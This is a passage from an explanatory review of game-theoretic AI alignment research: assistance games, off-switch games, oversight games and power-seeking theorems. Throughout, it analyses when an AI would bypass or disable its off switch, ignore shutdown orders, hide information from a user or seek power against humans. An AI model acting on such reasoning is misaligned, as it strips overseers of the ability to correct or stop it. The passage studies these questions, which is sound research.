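A's best responses are the same as before, so the two policies form a Nash equilibrium. Averaged over all θ, the total is 69.27, compared with 69.00 when H ignores A. It would be 69.28 if A knew θ, so H's three actions convey nearly everything A needs.

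The agents could also use a reversed code, in which H makes two staples to ask for paperclips. This is another equilibrium, with an average total of about 68.3. But if H uses the direct code while A expects the reversed one, then with θ = 0.9, H makes two paperclips, A makes 90 staples, and the total is 10.8 instead of 82.8. As in the box game, a shared goal does not determine which equilibrium the agents reach.

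Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared demonstrating with teaching in a simulation. H steers a robot across a grid, and the robot then acts alone from a random position. An H that demonstrates its best behaviour goes straight to the most rewarding spot and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the grid. In their example, an H that teaches visits both rewarding areas. In tests with 500 random goals per condition, the robot lost less reward after teaching than after demonstration. It did best when it expected H to be moderately reliable, because a robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from H's path, and one that expects perfect behaviour can't distinguish between the many goals that would lead H to take the same path.

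A program played H in these tests, and real people may teach less well. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) suggests that people may find it easier to give a near-optimal demonstration than to teach optimally, because an optimal teacher also has to think about how the robot learns.

### When A expects H to teach

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows what A can gain by assuming that H is teaching. In the paper's example, H and A are building one of two shapes and have two blocks left to place. Shape 1 needs both blocks at the side, while Shape 2 needs one at the side and one on top. H places a block, then A places the last one. Each correct block earns 1 point and each incorrect block loses 1.

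Suppose A gives shape 1 a prior probability of 0.2 and assumes that H ignores it. An H that wants shape 1 always starts at the side, and one that wants shape 2 does so half the time. After seeing a block at the side, A therefore gives shape 1 a probability of

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

A puts its block on top and completes shape 2. If H starts on top instead, A is certain that H wants shape 2 and puts its block at the side. If H wants shape 1, H cannot get it, however rational A assumes H to be. The same happens whenever the prior probability of shape 1 is below 1/3.

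Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this with one more round of reasoning:

1. H imagines an A that takes its actions at face value and sometimes makes mistakes.
2. An H that wants shape 2 starts on top, because A is then surer of the goal and makes fewer mistakes.
3. An H that wants shape 1 starts at the side, where a mistake by A would complete the right shape.
4. The real A assumes that H reasons this way, so it takes a block at the side to mean shape 1 and completes that shape.

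They call this A corrigible because H can steer it to either shape, whatever its prior. They prove that the resulting policies are optimal if H is perfectly rational, every goal has its own signalling actions, and signalling does not reduce the reward. Computing these policies takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each agent. The paperclip game does not meet their conditions, because it has only three signals for infinitely many goals and H loses a little of its own output by signalling at θ = 0.49.

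A also has to be right that H is teaching. With a prior of 0.2 for shape 1, the block example gives these average scores:

| | H ignores A | H teaches |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes H's action at face value** | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| **A assumes that H teaches** | 1.2 | 2 |

A does worse when it wrongly expects H to teach than when it wrongly expects H not to. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves a general version of this result for games with a shared payoff. If H ignores A when choosing its actions, A's best response is to be literal, meaning that it expects no teaching, so expecting teaching cannot help. If H does teach, it plans for a literal A, so its teaching cannot make that pair worse off.

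Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that H has more control over an A that expects to be taught, even if A's model of H is inaccurate. In the block example, H can get either shape from such an A, but only if H knows the code. They tested this only by calculating A's beliefs in the example for different priors and levels of rationality, so the test does not show whether people would learn the code.

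### An assistant that builds houses

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only with very few possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) reports fewer than 20 in earlier work and more than 10⁴⁰⁰ in its own game, which takes place in a version of the block-building video game Minecraft. H sees the plan of a house, and A has to help build it without seeing the plan. The building area measures 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and each position can hold one of ten block types, including air. Both agents gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal and lose 1 point for each incorrect one.

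Laidlaw and colleagues first fixed a model of H and then trained A to respond to it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that learns directly from rewards, did poorly. Early in training, most of A's blocks were wrong, so A learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from acting on it. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go, with a neural network that has four outputs:

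- the probability of each block type at each position in the finished house
- H's likely next action
- promising actions for A
- the total reward that A can expect from the current position

A search procedure uses these outputs to simulate possible futures and choose an action. Each simulation samples H's next move and averages the reward over the houses that H might want. The table shows results with a simulated H and houses that A had not seen in training.

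| Assistant | House completed | H's building actions | Share of house built by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The quality of the assistant depends on the model of H. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared eight models of H with them. The people completed 25% of a house in three minutes on average. A model trained with PPO to maximize reward completed 79%, and a model that only imitated people completed 9%. A model that combined imitation with planning completed 26%, and Laidlaw and colleagues used it to train their final assistant.

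They compared AssistanceZero with two assistants built with methods similar to those behind language models. One predicted H's next actions and carried them out when it was confident, much as code autocomplete does. The other also learned to imitate an expert human assistant. With the improved model of H, these two assistants reduced H's building actions from 245 to 240 and 241, while AssistanceZero reduced them to 179.

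In a study with real people, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Some noted that AssistanceZero learned from corrections, removing similar blocks after a participant removed one or two wrong ones.

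The study did not include an assistant trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a system's outputs and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF can encourage deception because people sometimes approve of bad outputs, whereas an assistance game rewards A for achieving the real goal. In Minecraft, a computer can check the house against the plan. For language models, they propose hidden software tests or a second model as the judge. A would then have no reason to fool the user, but it could still gain from errors made by the tests or the judge.

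### When a helpful assistant hides information

The original game assumes that both agents see the whole state. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and ask whether an A that shares H's goal would ever limit what H sees. They define an action as interfering with H's observations if another action would have the same effects and rewards but give H more information about the state.

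A may interfere with what H sees in order to pass on information that only A has. Suppose H wants to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips, and asks for a list of available versions. A knows which versions are compatible with H's other software but can't send H a message. A's best policy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list, so that any version H picks will be compatible.

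Emmons and colleagues prove that A never needs to interfere if it has no private information, or if it can freely tell H everything it knows. They caution that real messages take time to read and that H may misunderstand them. If H knows A's policy, the shortened list gives H more useful information than the full one, because H can tell that the missing versions are incompatible. They prove that when H can take A's whole policy into account in this way, some optimal pair of policies involves no interference.

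A may also interfere to find out what H wants. Suppose H is choosing between two computers with fast central processors, and A will later choose between a computer of that type and one with fast graphics chips. A could make one of H's options look like the graphics type, so that H's choice reveals which type H prefers. Emmons and colleagues show that A doesn't need to interfere if H can communicate its preferences or is willing to signal them through an otherwise worse choice.

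A third reason is that H makes mistakes. Suppose one of two settings for a command is worth 0 to H and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary shows only which setting is better. If H follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, H gets an average of about 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. H often picks the wrong setting after reading in the manual that the better one is worth only 1. After reading the summary, H expects the better setting to be worth 4 and so makes fewer mistakes overall. The difference is small and depends on this model of human error.

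Emmons and colleagues explored the trade-off in a simulated choice between five products. Each product's value is the sum of one number that H sees and another that A may see. A can hide products from H but can't tell H what it knows. When H chose almost at random, A did best by hiding four products, so that A made the choice instead of H. When H was more reliable, hiding too many products wasted H's information. If A had no private information, hiding products only reduced the reward.

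They call this behaviour interference rather than deception because an H that knows A's policy can still form accurate beliefs. Users of real assistants rarely know the policy, so a user who discovers missing information can't tell from that alone whether the assistant was trying to help.

### Learning together with a guarantee

AssistanceZero works well in tests, but Laidlaw and colleagues do not prove how close it comes to the best possible result. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives such a guarantee for a simpler game with T rounds. In each round, H sees its current goal and acts. A sees H's action but not the goal, then responds. Both receive a reward, which A sees. H's goal may change from round to round.

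They compare the agents' total reward with 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the total that the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight, would have received. The agents' shortfall from this target grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero. This bound improves to √T if H and A agree beforehand on a code that lets H use a series of actions to tell A which policy to adopt.

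The algorithm relies on H changing its plan rarely and on A adapting quickly when H does. A learns a response to each action H can take by running a separate learning process for each one.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. Their guarantee covers the worst case, so it can be weak in an easy game. In the paperclip game, it guarantees 63% of the best average total, or about 43.8. A would average 51.5 if it always made 50 of each and learned nothing.

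The guarantee requires both agents to run the prescribed algorithms, so a person would have to follow the one prescribed for H. It also requires the sequence of goals to be fixed before play begins. This excludes cases like Bob's, where what the system showed him changed his preferences. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning is fundamentally limited when goals can depend on earlier rounds.

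### What the shared goal leaves out

In all of these games, A fails H only through ignorance, miscalculation or poor coordination. A small change to the paperclip game shows what happens when A also has a goal of its own. Suppose A receives H's reward plus 1 for every paperclip that A makes. H's θ is 0.2, and A knows it:

| A makes | Reward to H from A's output | Reward to A from its output |
|---|---|---|
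| 90 paperclips | 18 | 108 |
| 50 of each | 50 | 100 |
| 90 staples | 72 | 72 |

A makes paperclips, although staples would be worth four times as much to H. Learning more about θ can't help, because A already knows it. H even has a reason to mislead A. If A believed θ was 0, it would expect a payoff of 100 from making 50 of each and 90 from either alternative. It would then make 50 of each, and H would get 50 instead of 18. In the original game, H gains nothing by giving a rational A a false belief about θ, because A would use the truth to do what is best for H.

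Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute misalignment entirely to missing information. If they are wrong, a conflict like this one would remain even if the AI had that information.

The game also assumes that H knows its own goal. Participants in the Minecraft study saw the plan as a transparent overlay, but someone planning a real house may still be deciding what they want. A single θ also leaves out disagreements between people. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) adds that a mandate to act requires more than an inferred preference. An assistant might correctly infer that someone wants a bill paid but not have permission to use their bank account.

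Like most two-agent models, the game also leaves out how A came to have its objective. Laidlaw and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they tried to improve PPO by rewarding A only for its own actions. They warn that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because A might stop H from building in order to place the blocks itself. They could identify the problem in advance because they had written the reward. It would be harder to spot in an objective that a system learned during training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend designing machines that provably converge to the right purpose, but in their game only A's beliefs about θ have to converge. A already aims to serve H from the first step, and the argument that an uncertain A would let H switch it off starts from the same assumption.

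## When the AI lets the human switch it off

The off-switch game applies the shared goal of an assistance game to a single decision about shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses it to examine the argument that an AI system with almost any goal seems to have a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival. Stuart Russell sums up this argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

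In the game, A is considering an action that is worth u to H. H knows u, but A has only a probability distribution over it. A moves first and has three options:

- **Act at once.** This bypasses the off switch, and both agents get u.
- **Switch itself off.** Both get 0.
- **Wait.** A tells H what it plans to do. H then permits the action, and both get u, or switches A off, and both get 0.

### Why A waits for a rational human

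A rational H permits the action when u is positive and stops it when u is negative. If A waits, the payoff is therefore the larger of u and 0, written max(u, 0). The proof that waiting is at least as good as the other options takes three steps:

1. Whatever u is, max(u, 0) is at least u and at least 0.
2. The average of max(u, 0) over A's beliefs is therefore at least the average of u, and at least 0.
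3. The average of max(u, 0) is the value of waiting, the average of u is the value of acting, and 0 is the value of switching off.

If A thinks that u could be positive and could also be negative, waiting is strictly better than both alternatives.

Suppose A believes that u is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Acting is worth the average, 10, and switching off is worth 0. The action is good with probability 0.6, and a good action is worth 30 on average, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Waiting is worth 8 more than acting because H stops the bad actions, which have probability 0.4 and are worth −20 on average.

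A benefits from waiting only because H's decision depends on u. If lightning hit the switch half the time, regardless of u, waiting would be worth 5 and A would rather act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the same happens in any model that treats H as a part of the environment that presses the switch with a fixed probability.

### When H makes mistakes

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, analysed an H that makes the wrong choice with some probability. Let that probability be ε, whether the action is good or bad. In the example, waiting is then worth

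18(1 − ε) − 8ε = 18 − 26ε

If ε is below 8/26, or about 0.31, this is more than the 10 from acting. If H errs more often than that, A bypasses the switch, even though its only goal is still H's good.

Wängberg and colleagues' formula also allows different error rates for good and bad actions. Waiting is worth 10, the same as acting, if H permits every action, but only 9 if H stops all of the bad actions and half of the good ones. In this example, A therefore has a reason to bypass an overcautious H but not an overly permissive one.

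Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead used the Boltzmann rule, under which costly mistakes are rarer. If A's belief about u follows a normal distribution, the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

(variance of A's belief) × (H's responsiveness) − |mean of A's belief| × (probability that H overrules A)

Responsiveness is the average rate at which H becomes more likely to permit the action as u rises. The second term is what A would lose if H overruled it at random. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool has little doubt about what it should do. The toddler's use of an off switch would depend very little on how well the car was driving, so waiting for the toddler's decision would only do harm.

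A designer could make A defer more by making it less certain than the evidence justifies. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this lowered the value A produced, and the loss was greater when A had more actions to choose from.

Corrigibility is therefore a property of the whole game. With the same goal, A may leave its off switch alone if the person in charge is careful but disable it if that person is careless.

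### Fully updated deference

Suppose A has watched H for months and now believes that u lies between 5 and 15. Acting is still worth 10. Waiting for a rational H is also worth 10, since H would permit the action in every case, and A gains nothing by waiting. If H errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 9, so A acts without waiting.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this objection under the name "fully updated deference". Uncertainty gives A a reason to defer only while A can still learn from H's decisions. Once A has learned all it can, it no longer has that reason, though H may still want to be able to switch A off.

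A may have a reason to bypass the switch even before then. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that H's decision is A's only source of information in their game. If there were another source, A might disable the switch, learn the action's value u and then decide for itself. If A has the original belief and H errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 15.4. Learning u exactly by other means is worth 18 minus any utility A loses in the process, so A would disable the switch if that loss were below 2.6.

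*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) generalizes the argument. It considers a capable agent that regards its goal as settled and doesn't expect human intervention to teach it about that goal or correct its errors. Any chance of intervention then lowers what the agent expects to achieve, unless its goal depends on the welfare of the people who can intervene. Clark accepts that an agent that is truly uncertain about its goal would rather defer, under the off-switch literature's assumptions about beliefs and human rationality.

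One reply is that an A with correct beliefs does no harm by acting, since the action is good for H. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) supports a version of this reply. It considers an assistance game in which A has learned the hidden variable that only H knew at first. The paper proves that A will still shut down whenever a vigilant H would ask it to, if A can control its own shutdown, H never asks needlessly, and A knows everything else that H has observed.

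That last condition is hard to meet, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a different reply for when it fails. Even if A knows H's goal exactly, H may know a fact about the world that A does not. Suppose the action is worth 10 normally but −30 if H has seen a hazard that A can't detect. If A gives the hazard a probability of 10%, acting has an expected value of 6 and waiting for a rational H has an expected value of 9. A then has a reason to wait even though it already knows H's goal.

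### When A's beliefs are wrong

These replies assume that A's probabilities are accurate. Suppose A is sure that u lies between 5 and 15, but u is actually uniform between −40 and 60, and H errs 1% of the time. A acts without waiting, and H gets 10 on average instead of the 17.74 it would get if A waited.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) argues that people need a shutdown button for cases where every other safeguard has failed. In his example, A chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on which of two equally likely goals H has. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has written a plus sign instead of a minus in A's reward function, which would make A value the risky option at 2 or 54.

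The faulty A takes the risky option whatever H orders. If H then tells it to shut down, it carries on, because it expects at least 2 from continuing and 0 from stopping. In 5% of all cases, the fault coincides with the goal under which the risky option is worth −50, which lowers H's expected payoff by 2.5. Since H can never gain more than 2, H's expected payoff is negative whatever H does.

Carey then tries several repairs:

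| Change to A | Result for H |
|---|---|
| A must obey the shutdown order | 0.9 on average |
| The same, but A can avoid the place where the order applies | Negative on average |
| A also gets a large reward for shutting down | 0, because a working A shuts down too |
| Instead, shutting down earns A as much as it would expect from continuing | Works if avoiding the button costs A a little, fails if it brings A a small gain |

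The theorems about deference do not cover this example because they assume that A's probabilities for H's goal are correct. Carey says that a wrong prior could cause the same failure as the wrong sign.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend that designers represent the AI's uncertainty accurately. Carey responds that the AI would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and goals is computationally intractable. He wants shutdown to depend on weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified module works correctly.

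### What obedience costs

If A always obeyed H, it would avoid some of these failures but would also carry out H's mistakes. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study this trade-off in a repeated game in which H gives an order each round and A decides whether to follow it. They prove that following every order is A's best policy if and only if H is rational.

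If H sometimes gives bad orders, A can do better by inferring H's goal from all the orders so far and choosing the action that best serves that goal. As it learns, A ends up following only the orders that are right. The less reliable H is, the more A eventually gains from inferring the goal, but the longer it takes to do so, because A learns less from each order.

These results again assume that A has the right model. In Milli and colleagues' game, A describes each action by a list of features and tries to learn how much H cares about each one. Suppose three actions score −1, 0 and 1 on every feature that A knows about, and H orders the action that scores 0. Whatever weights A gives the features, it rates one of the other two actions at least as highly, so it never follows the order. But H may have an excellent reason for the order that involves a feature missing from A's list.

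Milli and colleagues found that an AI whose model of human preferences is missing relevant features obeys less than it should and can do worse than an AI that always follows orders. Adding irrelevant features to the model makes the AI more obedient, and it still does better than one that always follows orders. They therefore suggest giving the AI a model with too many features rather than too few.

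Whether A obeys also depends on how it estimates H's goal. One standard method, maximum likelihood, picks the goal that makes H's orders most probable. Milli and colleagues prove that an A using this method will follow H's first order if any A that acts on an estimate of H's goal would. If it rejects the first order, its model is probably missing a feature, and it can respond by becoming more obedient. Carey objects that a system protected against some kinds of modelling error may still resist correction when it has another kind.

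### When a rational H lacks information

In the original game, H knows everything A knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and lets each agent see only part of the state. Both agents still receive the same payoff, H is perfectly rational, and asking H does not lower the payoff.

In their main example, H wants to delete some files. H knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. A has a piece of code and knows whether it is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

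| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

If A always waits, H does best to permit the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. Under the best pair of policies, A runs legacy code immediately and waits only with modern code, which H again permits only on version 2.0. This raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. A bypasses H, even though H is perfectly rational, because H can't see the code and would stop legacy code that works.

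Garber and colleagues prove that A can always wait in optimal play if H knows everything A knows, and that A never needs to wait if it knows everything H knows. They also show that giving H more information, or A less, can make A wait less.

Their example for H has three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 1 | −5 |
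| **Version 1.1** | −2 | 3 |
| **Version 2.0** | 3 | 3 |

A sees the type of code. H sees either just the first digit of the version number or the whole number. The average payoffs, when H responds as well as it can, are:

| A's policy | H sees the first digit | H sees the whole number |
|---|---|---|
| Always wait | **1** | 1.17 |
| Run type A code, wait with type B | 0.83 | **1.33** |

A human who sees only the first digit of the version number can't tell version 1.0 from 1.1, so they have to stop type B code on both. The AI can't make up for this by running type A code on those versions without asking, since the payoffs of 1 and −2 add up to a loss. A human who sees the whole number can permit type B code on version 1.1 and stop it on 1.0. The code can then run in every case except the one with a payoff of −5, but only if the AI runs type A code without asking. If the AI asked about both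 types, a human on version 1.0 would not know which type it had and would stop both.

More information never lowers the payoff of the best pair of policies, but it gives the agents new ways to divide up the decisions, and the best of these may have A wait in fewer cases. More communication also never lowers this payoff, but it can make A wait less often. If A can tell H everything it has seen, it can always wait in optimal play. But Garber and colleagues show that in some games where A can send only a few different messages, adding one more message changes A from always waiting to almost never waiting.

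A's waiting can give H information. In the file example, an H that knows A's policy can conclude from the waiting that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues show that the surprising results also occur when H ignores what A's choice reveals. In that case, giving H more information can even lower the payoff.

Garber and colleagues argue that even if these policies give H the highest payoff, there is reason to worry that A sometimes doesn't wait, because the payoff function may leave out some of what H cares about. If A bypasses the switch to maximize an incomplete payoff, it could make H worse off.

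### Rewarding deference itself

In all these games A defers only when that serves H's reward. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, adds a separate reward for deferring. A maximizes a weighted sum of five quantities, with the heaviest weight first:

1. waiting for H, instead of acting or switching itself off
2. keeping the off switch working
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding changes that remove future options
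5. doing the task well

Nayebi proves that if the gaps between the weights are large enough, A always waits in the one-round game, regardless of what each side knows or how often H errs. Suppose that, in the earlier numerical example, waiting adds 100 to A's payoff and acting or switching itself off subtracts 100. If H errs 40% of the time, waiting is worth 107.6 and acting −90, compared with 7.6 and 10 before. A would also wait after narrowing its belief to between 5 and 15, so this design does not have the problem of fully updated deference.

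Because the design rewards A for waiting, it follows almost directly that A waits. How much the design lowers the payoff depends on what A can tell H. In the file-deletion example, an A that always waits gets 1 instead of 1.75 if it cannot send messages. If it can tell H which type of code it has, H can make the right choice every time and both get 2.

Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit to H are independent. An A that always waits can still do harm if H permits harmful actions, and an A that bypasses its switch may do good. To guarantee that H doesn't lose on average, he assumes that H stops any action H expects to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown does no harm on average.

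A real system would have to learn the five quantities and would learn them imperfectly. Nayebi shows that the probability of a failure is at most a constant times the combined errors in A's objective and its planning. This bound is useful when the errors are small everywhere, but it does not help with a fault like Carey's, because a wrong sign on the reward for waiting would be a very large error. Nayebi extends the guarantees to agents that act over many steps and create copies of themselves, but also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an agent will remain corrigible after an attacker has modified it in arbitrary ways.

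### When more autonomy cannot hurt H

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to a Markov game with many steps. At each step, a fixed, already trained policy proposes an action. A chooses to "play" or "ask", and at the same time H chooses to "trust" or "oversee". H can replace the action or shut the system down only if A asks and H oversees. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

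Their first theorem is about games in which H and A may have different rewards but still share part of their interests. It requires a Markov potential game, in which the values to the two agents have the form

- value to A = Φ + a term that depends only on H's policy
- value to H = Φ + a term that depends only on A's policy

The potential Φ depends on both policies and is the same for both agents. When A changes its policy, A's value changes by exactly as much as Φ does. H's value changes by that amount plus any change in H's separate term.

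Overman and Bayati prove that if A gains by playing more often instead of asking, H does not lose. Besides a potential Φ, the proof needs an "ask-burden" assumption, based on the idea that deferring is a burden. Without it, playing instead of asking could raise Φ by 1 but lower H's separate term by 5, so A would gain 1 and H would lose 4. The alignment guarantee therefore depends largely on assumptions about H's separate term.

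If H and A have identical rewards, their common value is always a potential for the game. In their second theorem, Overman and Bayati show that in this case a suitable reward, with penalties for unsafe actions and costs for asking and overseeing, allows a safe pair of policies that uses as little oversight as possible. Neither agent can improve on this pair by switching to another safe policy. They present their conditions as ones a designer must meet by setting the costs and penalties, and do not claim that existing AI systems meet them.

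### When H does not expect the warning

The two agents can fail to prevent harm even when they share a reward and A knows that an action is dangerous. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) uses the same choices of play, ask, trust and oversee, but gives each agent private information. H knows how much it values each outcome, and A knows whether its proposed action is safe.

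In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, which the human operator can't see from the floor. For this operator, the action is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. She gives the hazard a probability of 30%, so she expects

0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

She decides to trust the robot without knowing whether it will ask. She would oversee it only if she thought the hazard was more than about 34% likely. Asking carries a penalty of 100, and the robot expects it to change nothing, so the robot goes ahead and the stack falls.

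The two could do better if they agreed that the robot would ask only when it detected a hazard, and that the operator would then step in. The robot gives a probability of 0.5 to the operator having the priorities described above. Compared with never asking, the agreement is worth an average of

0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96

Without an agreement, the operator can learn over repeated rounds. She may become more suspicious after seeing enough accidents, or the robot may accept the loss from asking in one round so that she oversees it in the next. Either way, she responds at least one round too late to keep the first stack from falling.

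## Two agents with unrelated goals in a shared world

The warehouse robot and its operator both lose when the stack falls, because they share a reward. Suppose A instead has a goal unrelated to H's, so that what happens to H doesn't matter to A in itself. Whether they would still get in each other's way depends on what each of them finds useful. A modeller who knows neither goal therefore needs a measure such as POWER, which measures how useful a situation is without specifying what it would be used for.

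### Measuring usefulness without knowing the goal

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The optimal value of a state shows how well an agent can do from there with one particular reward function R. Averaging over many reward functions shows how useful the state is to an agent whose goal is unknown:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

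V*(s) is the optimal value of state s for R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the remaining value into an average reward per step.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in the "off" state stays there forever and can expect 0.5 per step, so the off state has a POWER of 0.5. An agent in a hall with two rooms can enter the better one and stay. The higher of two such numbers averages 2/3, so the hall has a POWER of about 0.67. A hall with three rooms has a POWER of 0.75, and one with nine rooms has 0.9.

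These figures depend on how the modeller draws the reward functions. If every reward function gave reward only in the off state, that state would have the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues avoid relying on one choice by asking what holds for most rearrangements of any reward function. A rearrangement assigns the same numbers to different states.

### What the theorems prove

Suppose an agent can end up in the off state, in room 1 or in room 2, and cares only about its average reward in the long run. There are six ways to assign the rewards 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 to these three states. The off state gets 0.9 in two of them, and in the other four the agent does better by staying on. With 1,000 rooms and 1,001 different rewards, switching off would be best in only one of every 1,001 assignments.

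The general proof pairs up reward functions. Call the two options "small" and "large":

1. Assume that everything the agent can do after choosing "small" has an exact counterpart after choosing "large". This is the symmetry condition. The large option then contains a copy of the small one, with different states in the same roles.
2. Take any reward function that makes "small" strictly better, and swap the rewards of each state and its counterpart.
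3. The swapped reward function makes "large" strictly better.
4. Every rearrangement that favours "small" therefore has a partner that favours "large", so "large" wins in at least as many rearrangements as "small".

If the large option also offers something with no counterpart in the small one, and that something is the single best choice for some reward function, then "large" wins strictly more often for some reward functions. Turner and colleagues prove matching results for POWER itself, so in these cases the agent tends to choose the option that leads to more POWER.

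The symmetry condition is hard to meet when the agent discounts the future, because the counterparts must match step by step. Suppose one room is a single step to the left, and two rooms lie to the right at the end of a corridor where the agent can't stop. The left room can't be swapped with either room on the right, because the agent reaches them at different times. If the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, the delay doesn't matter and the condition holds.

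The result about shutdown uses this long-run version. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can't leave, so if the agent could instead reach at least two other states where it can stay forever, under most rearrangements it does better by ending up somewhere other than shutdown. In Pac-Man, dying immediately leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of long-run outcomes within reach. Optimal players therefore tend to stay alive, even though most of the reward functions don't resemble the game's score.

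Turner and colleagues assume a finite environment that the agent sees in full, and a policy that is exactly optimal. Their long-run theorem covers where the agent ends up but not the route it takes. They also give an environment in which seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions. This is possible because POWER averages how much agents can gain, while the theorem counts how many reward functions favour an option.

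They conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to gather resources to the detriment of other agents, but say they do not yet understand formally when this happens. The theorems model only one agent, so they cannot show whether A's search for options leaves H worse off.

### Training H first and A second

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, studied this question with simulated agents on small grids. With two agents, POWER depends on which equilibrium the modeller picks, as the value of the junction did. Harris and Suo avoid this by training the agents one after the other:

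1. Draw a pair of reward functions, R_H and R_A.
2. Let A move at random, and train H until its policy is optimal for R_H.
3. Freeze H's policy, and train A until it has a best response for R_A.
4. Work out how much future reward each agent gets from every starting state when both follow these policies.
5. Repeat this for many pairs of reward functions and average the results, to give a POWER for each agent in each state.

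The model keeps H fixed because people would adapt much more slowly than a powerful AI system, much as evolution is far slower than people. A's POWER is the average value of an optimal policy, as in the single-agent case. H's POWER is how well H does, on average, alongside an A that H never learned to expect.

Two correlations summarize the results. The goal correlation, ρ_R, is the correlation between the rewards of H and A. The POWER correlation, ρ_P, is computed across states and is positive if the states that are useful to A also tend to be useful to H, and negative if they tend to be bad for H.

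The first environment was a 3 × 3 grid. The agents could pass through each other and share a cell, so there were 9 × 9 = 81 joint states. Every joint state had its own reward for each agent, drawn at random between 0 and 1.

When both agents had the same reward function, ρ_P was exactly 1 because they always received the same reward at the same moment. H had more POWER when it was in a corner and A was in the centre (0.9206) than when their positions were reversed (0.9139). H benefited more from A's freedom to move than from its own, since A was better at pursuing their common goal.

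With independent reward functions, the correlation between the two agents' POWER, ρ_P, was about −0.5. H still had more POWER in the centre than in a corner, but it now had less when A was in the centre. A's POWER was almost the same wherever H stood, because A had learned to exploit H's fixed policy nearly perfectly. Although the agents' goals were unrelated, positions that gave A more POWER tended to give H less. Harris and Suo call this pattern instrumental misalignment by default.

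They then gave the agents the same reward function with some probability and independent ones otherwise. Raising that probability raised ρ_R from 0 to 1. The POWER correlation stayed negative until ρ_R reached about 0.2, so in this grid a slight overall agreement between the goals did not end the opposition.

### The maze

The second environment was a maze with 31 open cells, and the agents' goals were always independent. With γ = 0.1, the agents cared almost entirely about the next few steps. With γ = 0.99, they planned far ahead. Harris and Suo ran each version twice, once with the agents free to share a cell (961 joint states) and once with sharing forbidden (930). The POWER correlations were:

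| | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| **Short-sighted (γ = 0.1)** | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| **Far-sighted (γ = 0.99)** | −0.32 | −0.45 |

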